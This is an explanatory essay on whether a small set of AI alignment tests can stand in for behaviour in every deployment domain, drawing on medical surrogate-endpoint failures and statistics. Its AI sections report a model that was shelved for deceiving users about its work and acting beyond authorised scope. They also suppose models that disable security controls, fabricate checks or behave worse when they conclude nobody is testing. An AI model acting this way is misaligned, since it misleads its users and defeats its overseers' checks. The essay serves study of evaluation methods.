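# When a small set of safety tests can stand in for an AI model's behaviour in every deployment domain

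## What a surrogate endpoint is and why AI developers face the same problem

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to obtain. The term comes from clinical trials. For example, doctors treat high blood pressure to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but a trial of a new drug may measure only blood pressure, on the assumption that a drug that lowers it will also prevent them.

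AI developers make a similar assumption when they run a small set of safety tests on a model and then release it to hospitals, law firms and software companies. They have only begun to ask when such a substitution is sound. Medical researchers have worked on that question for decades, and some of their mistakes harmed patients.

### Endpoints in medicine

The true endpoint is the outcome that matters. In medicine, this is how patients feel and function, or how long they live. Overall survival, the time until death from any cause, is the strictest example. It includes deaths from the treatment's side effects, which a measure tied to a single disease would miss.

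A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a cholesterol level, the amount of virus in the blood or a feature on a brain scan. Most biomarkers only provide information. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it instead of the true endpoint to judge a treatment. A few surrogates are closer to the patient's experience than a laboratory reading is. Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, in place of overall survival.

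Researchers use surrogates mainly because deaths are rare and take a long time to observe. Suppose 2% of patients with a condition die each year, and a new drug would cut this to 1.5%. By the standard formula, a one-year trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Now suppose the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and patients typically vary by about 15 points around the mean. A trial that measures only blood pressure needs about 140 patients in each group and can finish in weeks. Measuring the true endpoint can also be unethical. For several vaccines, including the one against anthrax, researchers measure antibodies in the blood because they cannot expose volunteers to the disease.

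The researchers give up certainty. Many people with normal cholesterol develop heart disease, and many with high cholesterol never do. Doctors had been prescribing simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for about five years before a trial showed that it reduced heart disease, and that trial covered only patients who already had the condition. The assumption that the drug's effect on cholesterol would predict its effect on the heart turned out to be right. But a correlation between cholesterol and heart disease could not have established this in advance, because the assumption was about the drug's effects. Regulators nonetheless approve some drugs on surrogate evidence alone.

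### What an alignment evaluation measures

An AI model's alignment is the degree to which it does what people want it to do, within the limits they set. To evaluate alignment, a tester builds a situation in which the model could misbehave, runs the model through it many times and records how often it misbehaves. A capability test instead measures what the model can do when it tries.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the tests and safeguards for a model released that September, contains results on both capability and alignment. The company found that, with the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The alignment tests concern what the model does with such abilities. One checks whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to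 misbehave, while it works on difficult hacking problems. Others check whether it heeds warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. In that last case, a dishonest model might invent results instead of reporting that the search failed.

The two kinds of test support different conclusions. Breaking into a secure system once shows that a model can do it, but even after a model has declined a thousand planted opportunities, we can only infer whether it would decline the next one in another setting.

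Scoring is simple when misbehaviour leaves a trace that a program can check, such as a deleted file or an unauthorised payment. Much misbehaviour, such as a misleading answer, leaves no such trace, so somebody has to read the output to detect it. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of another. The judge receives the task, a record of what the tested model did and a written standard, and returns a verdict. The developer then adds up the verdicts.

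Judges make mistakes, and when misbehaviour is rare, even small error rates can greatly distort the measured rate. If 100 of 10,000 records contain real misbehaviour, a judge that catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will flag 90 bad records and 198 good ones. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%. A comparison between two models is less distorted if the judge errs equally often on both. Its error rates could differ if, for example, the newer model writes more persuasive accounts of its own conduct.

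The scoring rule also affects the result. In one of its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, OpenAI gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. If the attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of single attempts would resist all 100 attempts in a series only about 37% of the time.

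### Why developers need a substitute

The true endpoint for an AI model is the rate of misbehaviour in a given deployment domain, which is a kind of use with its own tasks, users, tools and possible harms. One difficulty is that there are many such domains. OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra promotes the model for both legal work and software engineering, and quotes a customer who tested it on trading intuition. The system card adds tests of health conversations and separate rules for users under 18. OpenAI also doesn't choose all the domains itself. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the planned release covered paying ChatGPT users, businesses and API developers, who are outside programmers who build the model into their own products, some of which did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

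Rare failures make testing AI models difficult too. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000 in some domain, and a new version halves this rate. To detect the improvement with the same statistical confidence as in the drug trial above, the developer would need to examine about 470,000 realistic tasks for each version. In medicine or law, an expert might have to review many of the records. The developer would then have to repeat this work for the next domain, and for the next version of the model, which may be only weeks away.

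Deaths in a medical trial can take years to accumulate but are easy to count, whereas AI developers get data quickly but have trouble spotting the failures in it. A widely used model can perform hundreds of thousands of real tasks within days of its release, but a false statement in a legal memo may go unnoticed for months, or forever. Because some harms will come to light only in use, OpenAI continues to measure performance after launch and has added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let GPT-6 Astra use tools. Such monitoring can limit the damage from a bad release, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

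That decision has to be based on the tests available beforehand. A core test set is a small group of alignment evaluations whose results are meant to stand in for behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI is fairly candid about the gap between test results and behaviour elsewhere. Six days after publishing the system card, it expanded its account of the limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

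### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests can now stop a release. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, after internal testing (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had regressed from its predecessor on deception and on what the company calls "scope authorization". The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves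 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, and much the same property had counted in that release's favour instead of against it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

However, only the decision to release a model uses the tests as a surrogate endpoint in the full sense. When a model passes, the developer has seen nothing go wrong and must infer that little will go wrong elsewhere. When a model deceives users in a test, the developer has seen the misbehaviour itself and may reasonably hold the model back without knowing how often it would deceive users in a hospital. Holding it back can still be a mistake if the test provokes behaviour that would hardly ever occur in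 practice.

### A developer with three tests

For example, a developer might have a core test set of three alignment evaluations. The first measures honesty under pressure, meaning whether the model tells the truth when a lie would please the user or hide a failure. The second measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and the third whether it takes only authorised actions. The developer has customers in three domains and wants to know how the model behaves in each.

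| Deployment domain | Typical task | Example of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Check a patient's prescriptions for dangerous combinations | The model reports a check that it never ran |
| Law office | Draft a court filing from the client's documents | The model cites a ruling that does not exist |
| Coding agent | Repair a fault in a company's software | The model switches off a security control to finish the job |

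Three letters are enough to describe the situation.

- **Z** is the intervention, the change whose effect the developer wants to know. In medicine it would be the drug. Here it is a change to the model, such as a new round of training, with Z = 0 for the old version and Z = 1 for the new one.
- **S** is the core score, the average result on the three tests on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher is better.
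- **T** is the misbehaviour rate in a domain: the share of real tasks in which the model does something that an expert in that field, with the complete record to hand, would count as misbehaviour. Lower is better. Each domain has its own rate, so there is a T(clinic), a T(law) and a T(coding).

Suppose the old version scores 90 for honesty, 96 for refusal and 84 for staying within authorised actions, and the new version scores 96, 98 and 94. The core score S then rises from 90 to 96, so the effect of the change on S, written ΔS, is +6. The developer's customers care about the effects on the three misbehaviour rates, ΔT(clinic), ΔT(law) and ΔT(coding), which nobody has measured at the time of release.

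S and T are different quantities, just as blood pressure and death rate are, so a core score of 96 does not mean that the model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks. Test designers often choose hard cases. OpenAI, for example, built one of its main sets of safety tests around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The developer needs independent evidence of how S and T move together before it can hope to learn from S whether T has gone up or down, and perhaps by how much.

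The average can also hide a decline in one score. If honesty had fallen from 90 to 85 while refusal rose to 98 and staying within authorised actions rose to 99, S would still have risen from 90 to 94. A developer looking only at the average would have missed the decline in honesty, which was one of the two regressions that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. For some purposes, it is therefore better to treat S as a list of the three scores.

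### The weak and the strong form of the question

In its weak form, the question is whether ΔS predicts ΔT(clinic), the change in one known domain. In principle, the developer can settle this by measurement. It would make several different changes to the model, measure how each affects the core score and the misbehaviour rate in the clinic, and check whether the first effect predicts the second. This would be expensive, but the clinic exists, its tasks can be studied and its doctors can say what counts as misbehaviour.

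The strong form of the question is whether ΔS predicts ΔT(d) for every domain d, including domains nobody has thought of yet. If the score improves but behaviour gets worse in even one domain, the answer is no, however well the tests predict behaviour in clinics, law offices and coding agents. Measurement alone cannot establish that the answer is yes, because some of the domains do not exist yet. A developer who studied a random sample of existing domains could draw a useful but weaker conclusion about most domains of that kind. To extend it to every domain, the developer would also need a reason to think that the same features of the model drive its behaviour on the tests and in any future use.

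Medicine generally relies only on the weak form. The amount of virus in the blood can stand in for illness and death in patients with HIV, but no regulator would accept it as evidence about heart disease. A developer that tests a model for one hospital on that hospital's own tasks is in a similar position. A developer that sells general access to its model and uses the same few tests to justify every sale is relying on something much closer to the strong form.

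## Treatments that improved the surrogate and failed the patient

Doctors have many times been wrong about even the weak form of the question, which concerns one disease and one treatment. In the five cases below, researchers knew that patients with a better reading on some measurement tended to live longer or stay healthier, and they had a treatment that improved the reading, so they expected it to help. Investigators then ran randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so a large difference in outcomes very probably comes from the treatment.

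In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew on several such failures to conclude that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" (quoted in Buyse, Saad and colleagues, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, 2022).

### Encainide and flecainide: suppressing premature heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with many such beats are more likely to die suddenly. Epidemiological studies had indicated that the beats added to this risk independently of how badly the heart was damaged, according to the record of a pilot study in CDEK, a database of clinical research. Drugs that suppressed the beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

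The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. Investigators first tried up to three drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. Every patient in the randomised comparison had therefore already responded on the surrogate. Of the first 2,309 recruits, 1,727 passed this selection stage and then received either the drug that had suppressed their premature beats or a placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

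The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators stopped the third drug, moricizine, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

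Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed patients. The usual explanation is that they slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in heart muscle that is short of blood. The causes of death fit this explanation. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and shock after a new heart attack killed 11 on the drugs and 3 on placebo. But the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances, so these milder signs would not have warned a doctor of the danger.

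### Torcetrapib: raising HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, even among patients who take statins. The drug torcetrapib improved two surrogates for heart attack risk. It raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL into other particles. It also lowers low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, and statin trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks.

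The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises ILLUMINATE, a trial that randomised 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, in the torcetrapib group, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, while HDL had hardly risen in the comparison group. The investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but stopped after a median of 550 days. By then 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, against 5.0% of the comparison group, and 1.2% had died, against 0.8%. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but still does harm.

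The first suspected cause of the deaths was blood pressure, which rose by 5.4 points in patients on torcetrapib and 0.9 in those not taking it. But patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died less often than the rest, at 0.9% against 1.5%. Another possible cause was aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Blood analysis reported in *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* confirmed that the drug raised it, and patients whose blood salts suggested a stronger hormonal effect did die more often. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, since the investigators made them after the fact and had not randomly assigned patients to the groups they compared. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) judged that such effects probably contributed to the deaths, because aldosterone also damages blood vessels directly.

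That left open whether raising HDL would have helped if the drug had done nothing else. *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls, 2007) had already given reason for doubt. Ultrasound measurements of the fatty deposits in 1,188 patients' arteries showed that torcetrapib did not slow the deposits' growth.

Evacetrapib, a CETP inhibitor that showed no sign of torcetrapib's other effects, allowed a cleaner test. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of 12,092 patients. HDL cholesterol rose by 133% on the drug, but 779 patients taking it had a cardiovascular event, against 776 on placebo. With so many events, a reduction in risk of more than about 9% is unlikely. Interest in CETP inhibitors has since shifted to LDL. *CETP inhibition may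 fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports a cardiologist's case for giving them to patients who cannot reach their LDL targets.

### Intensive glucose lowering in diabetes

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks and strokes. Doctors track blood sugar by measuring glycated haemoglobin, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects the average level over about three months. Many expected that lowering this share to normal would protect the heart, or at worst make no difference.

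The ACCORD trial randomised 10,251 patients to a glycated haemoglobin target below 6.0% or to a standard target of 7.0–7.9%. Doctors treating the intensive group combined insulin, metformin and several other drugs, as the European Society of Hypertension's *Hypertension 2008* notes, so the trial tested a target more than any single drug. The surrogate improved, with the median settling at about 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

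Over three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group died, against 203 in the standard group. The main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Within that outcome, intensive treatment reduced non-fatal heart attacks by about a quarter but increased cardiovascular deaths.

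Low blood sugar accounted for few of the deaths, according to NEJM Journal Watch, even though severe episodes were more common under intensive treatment. The excess risk appeared only in patients whose average glycated haemoglobin stayed above 7% despite the intensive treatment. The investigators never identified a cause. Perhaps adding drug after drug harmed patients who responded poorly, or perhaps those patients were already sicker in some way that nobody measured.

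### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, and people with denser bones have fewer fractures. Fluoride increases bone density, and some uncontrolled studies had suggested that it also reduced spinal fractures. Kleerekoper, who led a trial of fluoride in 84 women, wrote that such a reduction "would be expected" from the increase in density.

*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, followed up a four-year trial they had published in 1990. They randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis to fluoride or placebo and gave all of them calcium. In the women on fluoride, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine, a very large effect, and by 10–12% in parts of the hip. Yet these women had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They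 also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo.

The likely reason is that fluoride enters the mineral crystals and makes the new bone weaker than its density suggests. A scan that measures only the amount of mineral cannot detect this.

The dose may also have mattered. In letters published as *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, Kanis, Mallette and colleagues debated whether the trial's design had magnified the risks and hidden some of the benefits. Pooled evidence only partly supports that criticism. In *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) found that higher doses increased fractures outside the spine, but fluoride did not reduce spinal fractures at any dose.

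### Bevacizumab in metastatic breast cancer

Bevacizumab blocks a growth factor that tumours use to build new blood vessels. Patients with advanced cancer generally live longer when their tumours stay stable for longer, so progression-free survival looked like a reasonable early measure of the drug's benefit.

In the E2100 trial, investigators randomised 722 patients with metastatic breast cancer to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in 2008 based on progression-free survival. In two further trials, which combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy, the gain in progression-free survival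 was only about one to three months. When researchers pooled all three trials, with 2,447 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 months without it. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

Unlike CAST or ILLUMINATE, these trials did not show that the drug shortened lives. It delayed the cancer's progression without a corresponding improvement in survival, and it caused serious side effects, including high blood pressure and bleeding. Patients lived for more than a year after their cancer progressed, and the other treatments they received in that time may have evened out survival between the two groups. Some researchers have suggested that tumours grow back faster once a patient stops taking the drug. The side effects may also have cancelled a small benefit.

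Buyse and colleagues report that progression-free survival has not qualified as an acceptable substitute for overall survival in most of the solid tumours for which researchers have assessed it with individual patient data.

### Four routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets described four ways a treatment can improve a surrogate without a matching benefit to patients, or have a benefit that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

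- **Off the causal path.** The surrogate goes with the disease but does not cause the outcome. Changing it is then like cooling a thermometer to treat a fever.
- **Several paths.** The disease harms patients in more than one way, and the treatment affects only the way that runs through the surrogate.
- **Missed effects.** The treatment changes the disease in ways that the surrogate does not register.
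- **Unrelated actions.** The treatment does something else to the body, apart from the disease process, and this helps or harms the patient.

Fluoride is the easiest of the five cases to classify. The drug weakened the bone itself, and measurements of bone density did not detect the damage, so this is a missed effect. That category fits better than unrelated action because the drug affected the same thing osteoporosis affects, and a direct test of bone strength could have revealed the damage. By contrast, no improvement in measuring HDL would have revealed torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

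A surrogate can also miss a benefit. One of Fleming and DeMets's examples is a trial of interferon gamma in 128 patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells fail to kill bacteria. Researchers had expected the drug to restore that ability, but laboratory tests showed hardly any change. Yet only 14 of 63 patients on the drug had serious infections, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo. If the investigators had relied on the laboratory tests, they would have abandoned an effective treatment.

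Torcetrapib seems to have failed for two reasons. It had effects on aldosterone and blood pressure that were unrelated to blocking CETP and could explain the extra deaths. HDL cholesterol also seems to be largely off the causal path, because evacetrapib raised it much more, without those side effects, and brought no benefit. Whether blocking CETP is itself harmful remains disputed. The evacetrapib trial is evidence that it isn't, since it showed no excess of cardiovascular events and slightly fewer deaths from all causes.

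CAST is harder to classify. Most accounts hold that encainide and flecainide provoked fatal rhythms, an effect separate from suppressing premature beats. If so, premature beats might still cause sudden death, and a safer drug that suppressed them could prevent it. But the beats may only have been a sign of a diseased heart, in which case suppressing them could not have helped. The trial's results cannot show which is true, because the drugs did enough harm to hide a modest benefit from suppressing the beats.

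In ACCORD, the drop in non-fatal heart attacks suggests that blood sugar contributes to heart attacks. Blood pressure and cholesterol do too, which may be why the benefit was small. The extra deaths suggest that the intensive treatment also had some unrelated harmful effect, but this is a guess by elimination, since nobody has identified that effect.

A trial from November 2026 may be a better example of a disease with several paths. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level is largely inherited, and genetic studies indicate that it contributes to heart disease. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% in this trial of more than 8,300 patients but did not change the time to heart attacks, strokes and other major events. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik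 Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, a cardiologist, still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease, but suggests that lowering it may help only when other risk factors are poorly controlled, or only after longer treatment. Genes act over a lifetime, whereas these patients already had heart disease when they took their first dose. A measurement can therefore be a real cause of a disease and still be a poor surrogate for a treatment that starts late.

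Bevacizumab fits the scheme least well. Its failure is partly a missed effect, because progression-free survival is measured only until progression and so leaves out whatever the drug does afterwards. Its side effects would count as unrelated actions. But Buyse and colleagues describe a possibility outside the four routes, in which doctors see the surrogate and act on it. When a scan shows that a tumour has grown, they switch the patient to another drug. If that drug works, patients who progressed early can live as long as the others, and the surrogate will lose its predictive value even if it lies on the causal path.

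### Surrogates that have held up

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is probably the best-known successful surrogate. The virus causes the disease, and most of the damage depends on the virus continuing to multiply. In a 1997 trial with 1,156 patients, adding indinavir to two older drugs reduced viral load much further than the older drugs did alone. Only 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two.

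Blood pressure has a longer record. In *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death*, Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. For every 10-point reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), major cardiovascular events fell by about a fifth and deaths by 13%.

LDL cholesterol belongs in the same group. Ray told Campbell that drugs acting through five different pathways have lowered LDL and prevented cardiovascular events, with about 22% fewer events for each reduction of 38 mg/dl. Later that month, trial results showed that inclisiran, a drug that lowers LDL, reduced major cardiovascular events in patients already on standard treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). Regulators now trust LDL enough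 that in July 2026 they approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers it by more than half, before anyone had outcome data for the drug.

Some surrogates in cancer research do work. Disease-free survival is a good substitute for overall survival after surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. Using the surrogate could therefore roughly halve the length of a trial.

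These surrogates differ from the failures mainly in their outcome trials, since HDL and premature beats also had a convincing biological story. Some blood pressure drugs remove salt and water, others relax the vessels and others slow the heart. If they all prevent strokes, the reason is probably the lower pressure they have in common, because a peculiarity of one drug couldn't explain it. For HDL, no such set of successes existed when ILLUMINATE began. A surrogate is also more reliable if most of the harm passes through it, as it does with HIV.

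Even a good surrogate does not measure a drug's other effects. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 22 mg/dl relative to the comparison group. By Ray's rule, this should have prevented about 14% of major events, or somewhat less in so short a trial. Instead, patients on the drug had 25% more major events. LDL is the best-supported cholesterol measure, yet anyone relying on it alone would have approved the drug.

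### The same routes in AI safety tests

Each of the four routes can also affect a developer's core test set. The score can be off the causal path. For example, if an LLM judge rewards a humble tone, training may make the model sound humbler without making its reports more accurate. Misbehaviour can also have several paths. Training may stop the model from lying to please users, while in the clinic it mostly reports checks it never ran because it has lost track of its own work. The test can miss an effect if it scores only the final answer and the new version has begun to switch off security controls on the way to that answer. Finally, the training can have an unrelated action. Examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests may also teach it to recognise tests, and it may then behave worse whenever it concludes that nobody is testing it.

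## Individual-level surrogacy: does the surrogate carry the whole effect?

Several of the failed surrogates, including premature heartbeats and bone density, predicted individual patients' outcomes well. A surrogate that does this within a trial has individual-level surrogacy. The strict form, which the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined in 1989, also requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. His criteria make explicit what doctors assume when they trust a surrogate, but researchers can rarely establish that a surrogate meets them.

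### Prentice's four criteria

Prentice wanted a surrogate to "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint", in words quoted by Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*. By his definition, S is a surrogate for T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put this in symbols:

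P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

P(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate among patients who received treatment Z. If it equals P(S), the distribution among all patients, then the treatment makes no difference to S. Checking the definition strictly would require many trials, so Prentice proposed four criteria that researchers can examine within a single trial.

1. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
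2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion matters most. In the invented trial below, 200 patients receive a placebo and three other groups of 200 each receive a different drug. The surrogate is a reading after treatment, either good or poor, and the table entries are numbers of deaths.

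| Reading | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 24 of 150 (16%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Poor | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| All patients | 50 of 200 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |

All three drugs raise the number of good readings on the surrogate from 50 to 150, so a doctor who saw only the readings could not tell the drugs apart. Only Drug A meets the fourth criterion. With or without it, the risk of death is 10% for a patient with a good reading and 30% for a patient with a poor one. Drug A saves lives only by moving patients from a poor reading to a good one. It does this for half of all patients and lowers the risk of death for each by 20 percentage points, so the overall death rate falls by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. Among patients with the same reading,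 the death rate is 6 points higher with Drug B than with placebo, and 12 points higher with Drug C.

The general argument has the same form. The death rate in any treatment group is a weighted average:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over every reading s

If the fourth criterion holds, the first factor is the same in every group. The treatment can then change the death rate only by changing the second factor, the share of patients with each reading, so a treatment that doesn't affect S can't affect T.

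Conversely, a treatment that changes S does not always change T. It must do so if S has only two values and the third and fourth criteria hold, but Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a counterexample in which S has three values. The bad outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients in the three groups. The treatment moves patients out of the middle group in both directions, and the gains and losses cancel, so 56% of all patients have the bad outcome with or without it.

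*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. A doctor therefore couldn't draw certain conclusions about Drug B from Drug A's results.

### Why a non-significant result is not proof

Researchers usually check the fourth criterion by comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate reading and testing for a significant difference in outcome. If they find one, they can reject the surrogate. If they don't, the surrogate may carry the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect any part of the effect that the surrogate misses.

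Suppose a real trial produced the counts for Drug B. The leftover harm of 6 points would cancel more than half of the benefit a doctor would expect from the readings. Yet a standard test for that leftover harm would give a P value of about 0.2, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The investigators would need roughly 800 to 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a leftover effect of this size.

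Some researchers nonetheless treat a non-significant result as confirmation. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* analyses a randomised trial in patients with cancer of the upper throat. After accounting for early treatment failures, the analysts found P values above 0.10 for the treatment's remaining effect on five-year survival. They concluded that the surrogates had satisfied the fourth criterion, but Drug B would pass by the same reasoning.

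### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate explains, instead of testing whether it explains everything. Let β be the treatment's effect on T, and let β_S be the effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate reading. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β

If a drug cuts the death rate by 10 percentage points overall, but by 4 points among patients with the same reading, then PE = (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Drug A has no effect among patients with the same reading, so its PE is 1.

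Despite its name, PE is not a true proportion. Drug B changes the death rate by −4 points overall and by +6 points at a given reading, so PE = (−4 − 6)/(−4) = 2.5. Its effect through the reading is −10 points, two and a half times its total effect, because a harmful effect outside the reading offsets part of the benefit. For Drug C, PE = (2 − 12)/2 = −5. A value outside the range from 0 to 1 means that the effects through the surrogate and around it point in opposite directions, or that chance has distorted the estimates.

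Buyse and Molenberghs calculated PE for a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on a vision chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful. It raised the odds of the six-month loss by a factor of 2.01 and the odds of the one-year loss by a factor of 1.93. (The odds are the number of patients with the loss divided by the number without it.)

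Among patients with the same result at six months, the drug still raised the odds of the one-year loss by a factor of 1.44. Effects on odds multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms:

PE = (ln 1.93 − ln 1.44) / ln 1.93 = (0.66 − 0.36) / 0.66 ≈ 0.45

The leftover factor of 1.44 was not significant (P = 0.34), so the surrogate would have passed the usual test of the fourth criterion, even though by the best estimate it explained less than half of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for PE ran from −0.30 to 4.35, which rules out almost no value of interest. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

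The interval is wide because PE is a ratio whose denominator, the effect on the true endpoint T, is usually small and uncertain. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of the interval to exceed a high value such as 0.5 or 0.75. They argued that estimating PE with reasonable accuracy requires the effect on T to be more than four times its standard error, about twice what statistical significance requires. Researchers who have measured the effect on T that precisely hardly need a surrogate for that treatment.

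### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two quantities that answer separate questions. The relative effect compares the treatment's effect on T with its effect on S, written α:

RE = β / α

In the eye trial, RE = ln 1.93 / ln 2.01 = 0.94, so the drug affected both endpoints about equally. The adjusted association measures how strongly S and T are related among patients on the same treatment. Patients who had lost two lines by six months had 18.5 times the odds of losing three lines by one year.

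The trial measured the adjusted association far more precisely than the relative effect (RE), because every patient provides a pair of readings for estimating the association, while the whole trial provides only one comparison between drug and placebo. The interval for the association ran from 8.9 to 38.8, so the link was strong. The interval for RE ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the effect on final vision could have been anywhere from a fifth of the effect on the surrogate to about three times as large.

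The proportion explained (PE) combines the correlation between the surrogate S and the true endpoint T within treatment groups with the relative effect (RE), which is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. When both endpoints are normally distributed and standardised, PE equals this correlation divided by RE. Even with a perfect correlation, PE is only 0.5 if the treatment affects T twice as strongly as S.

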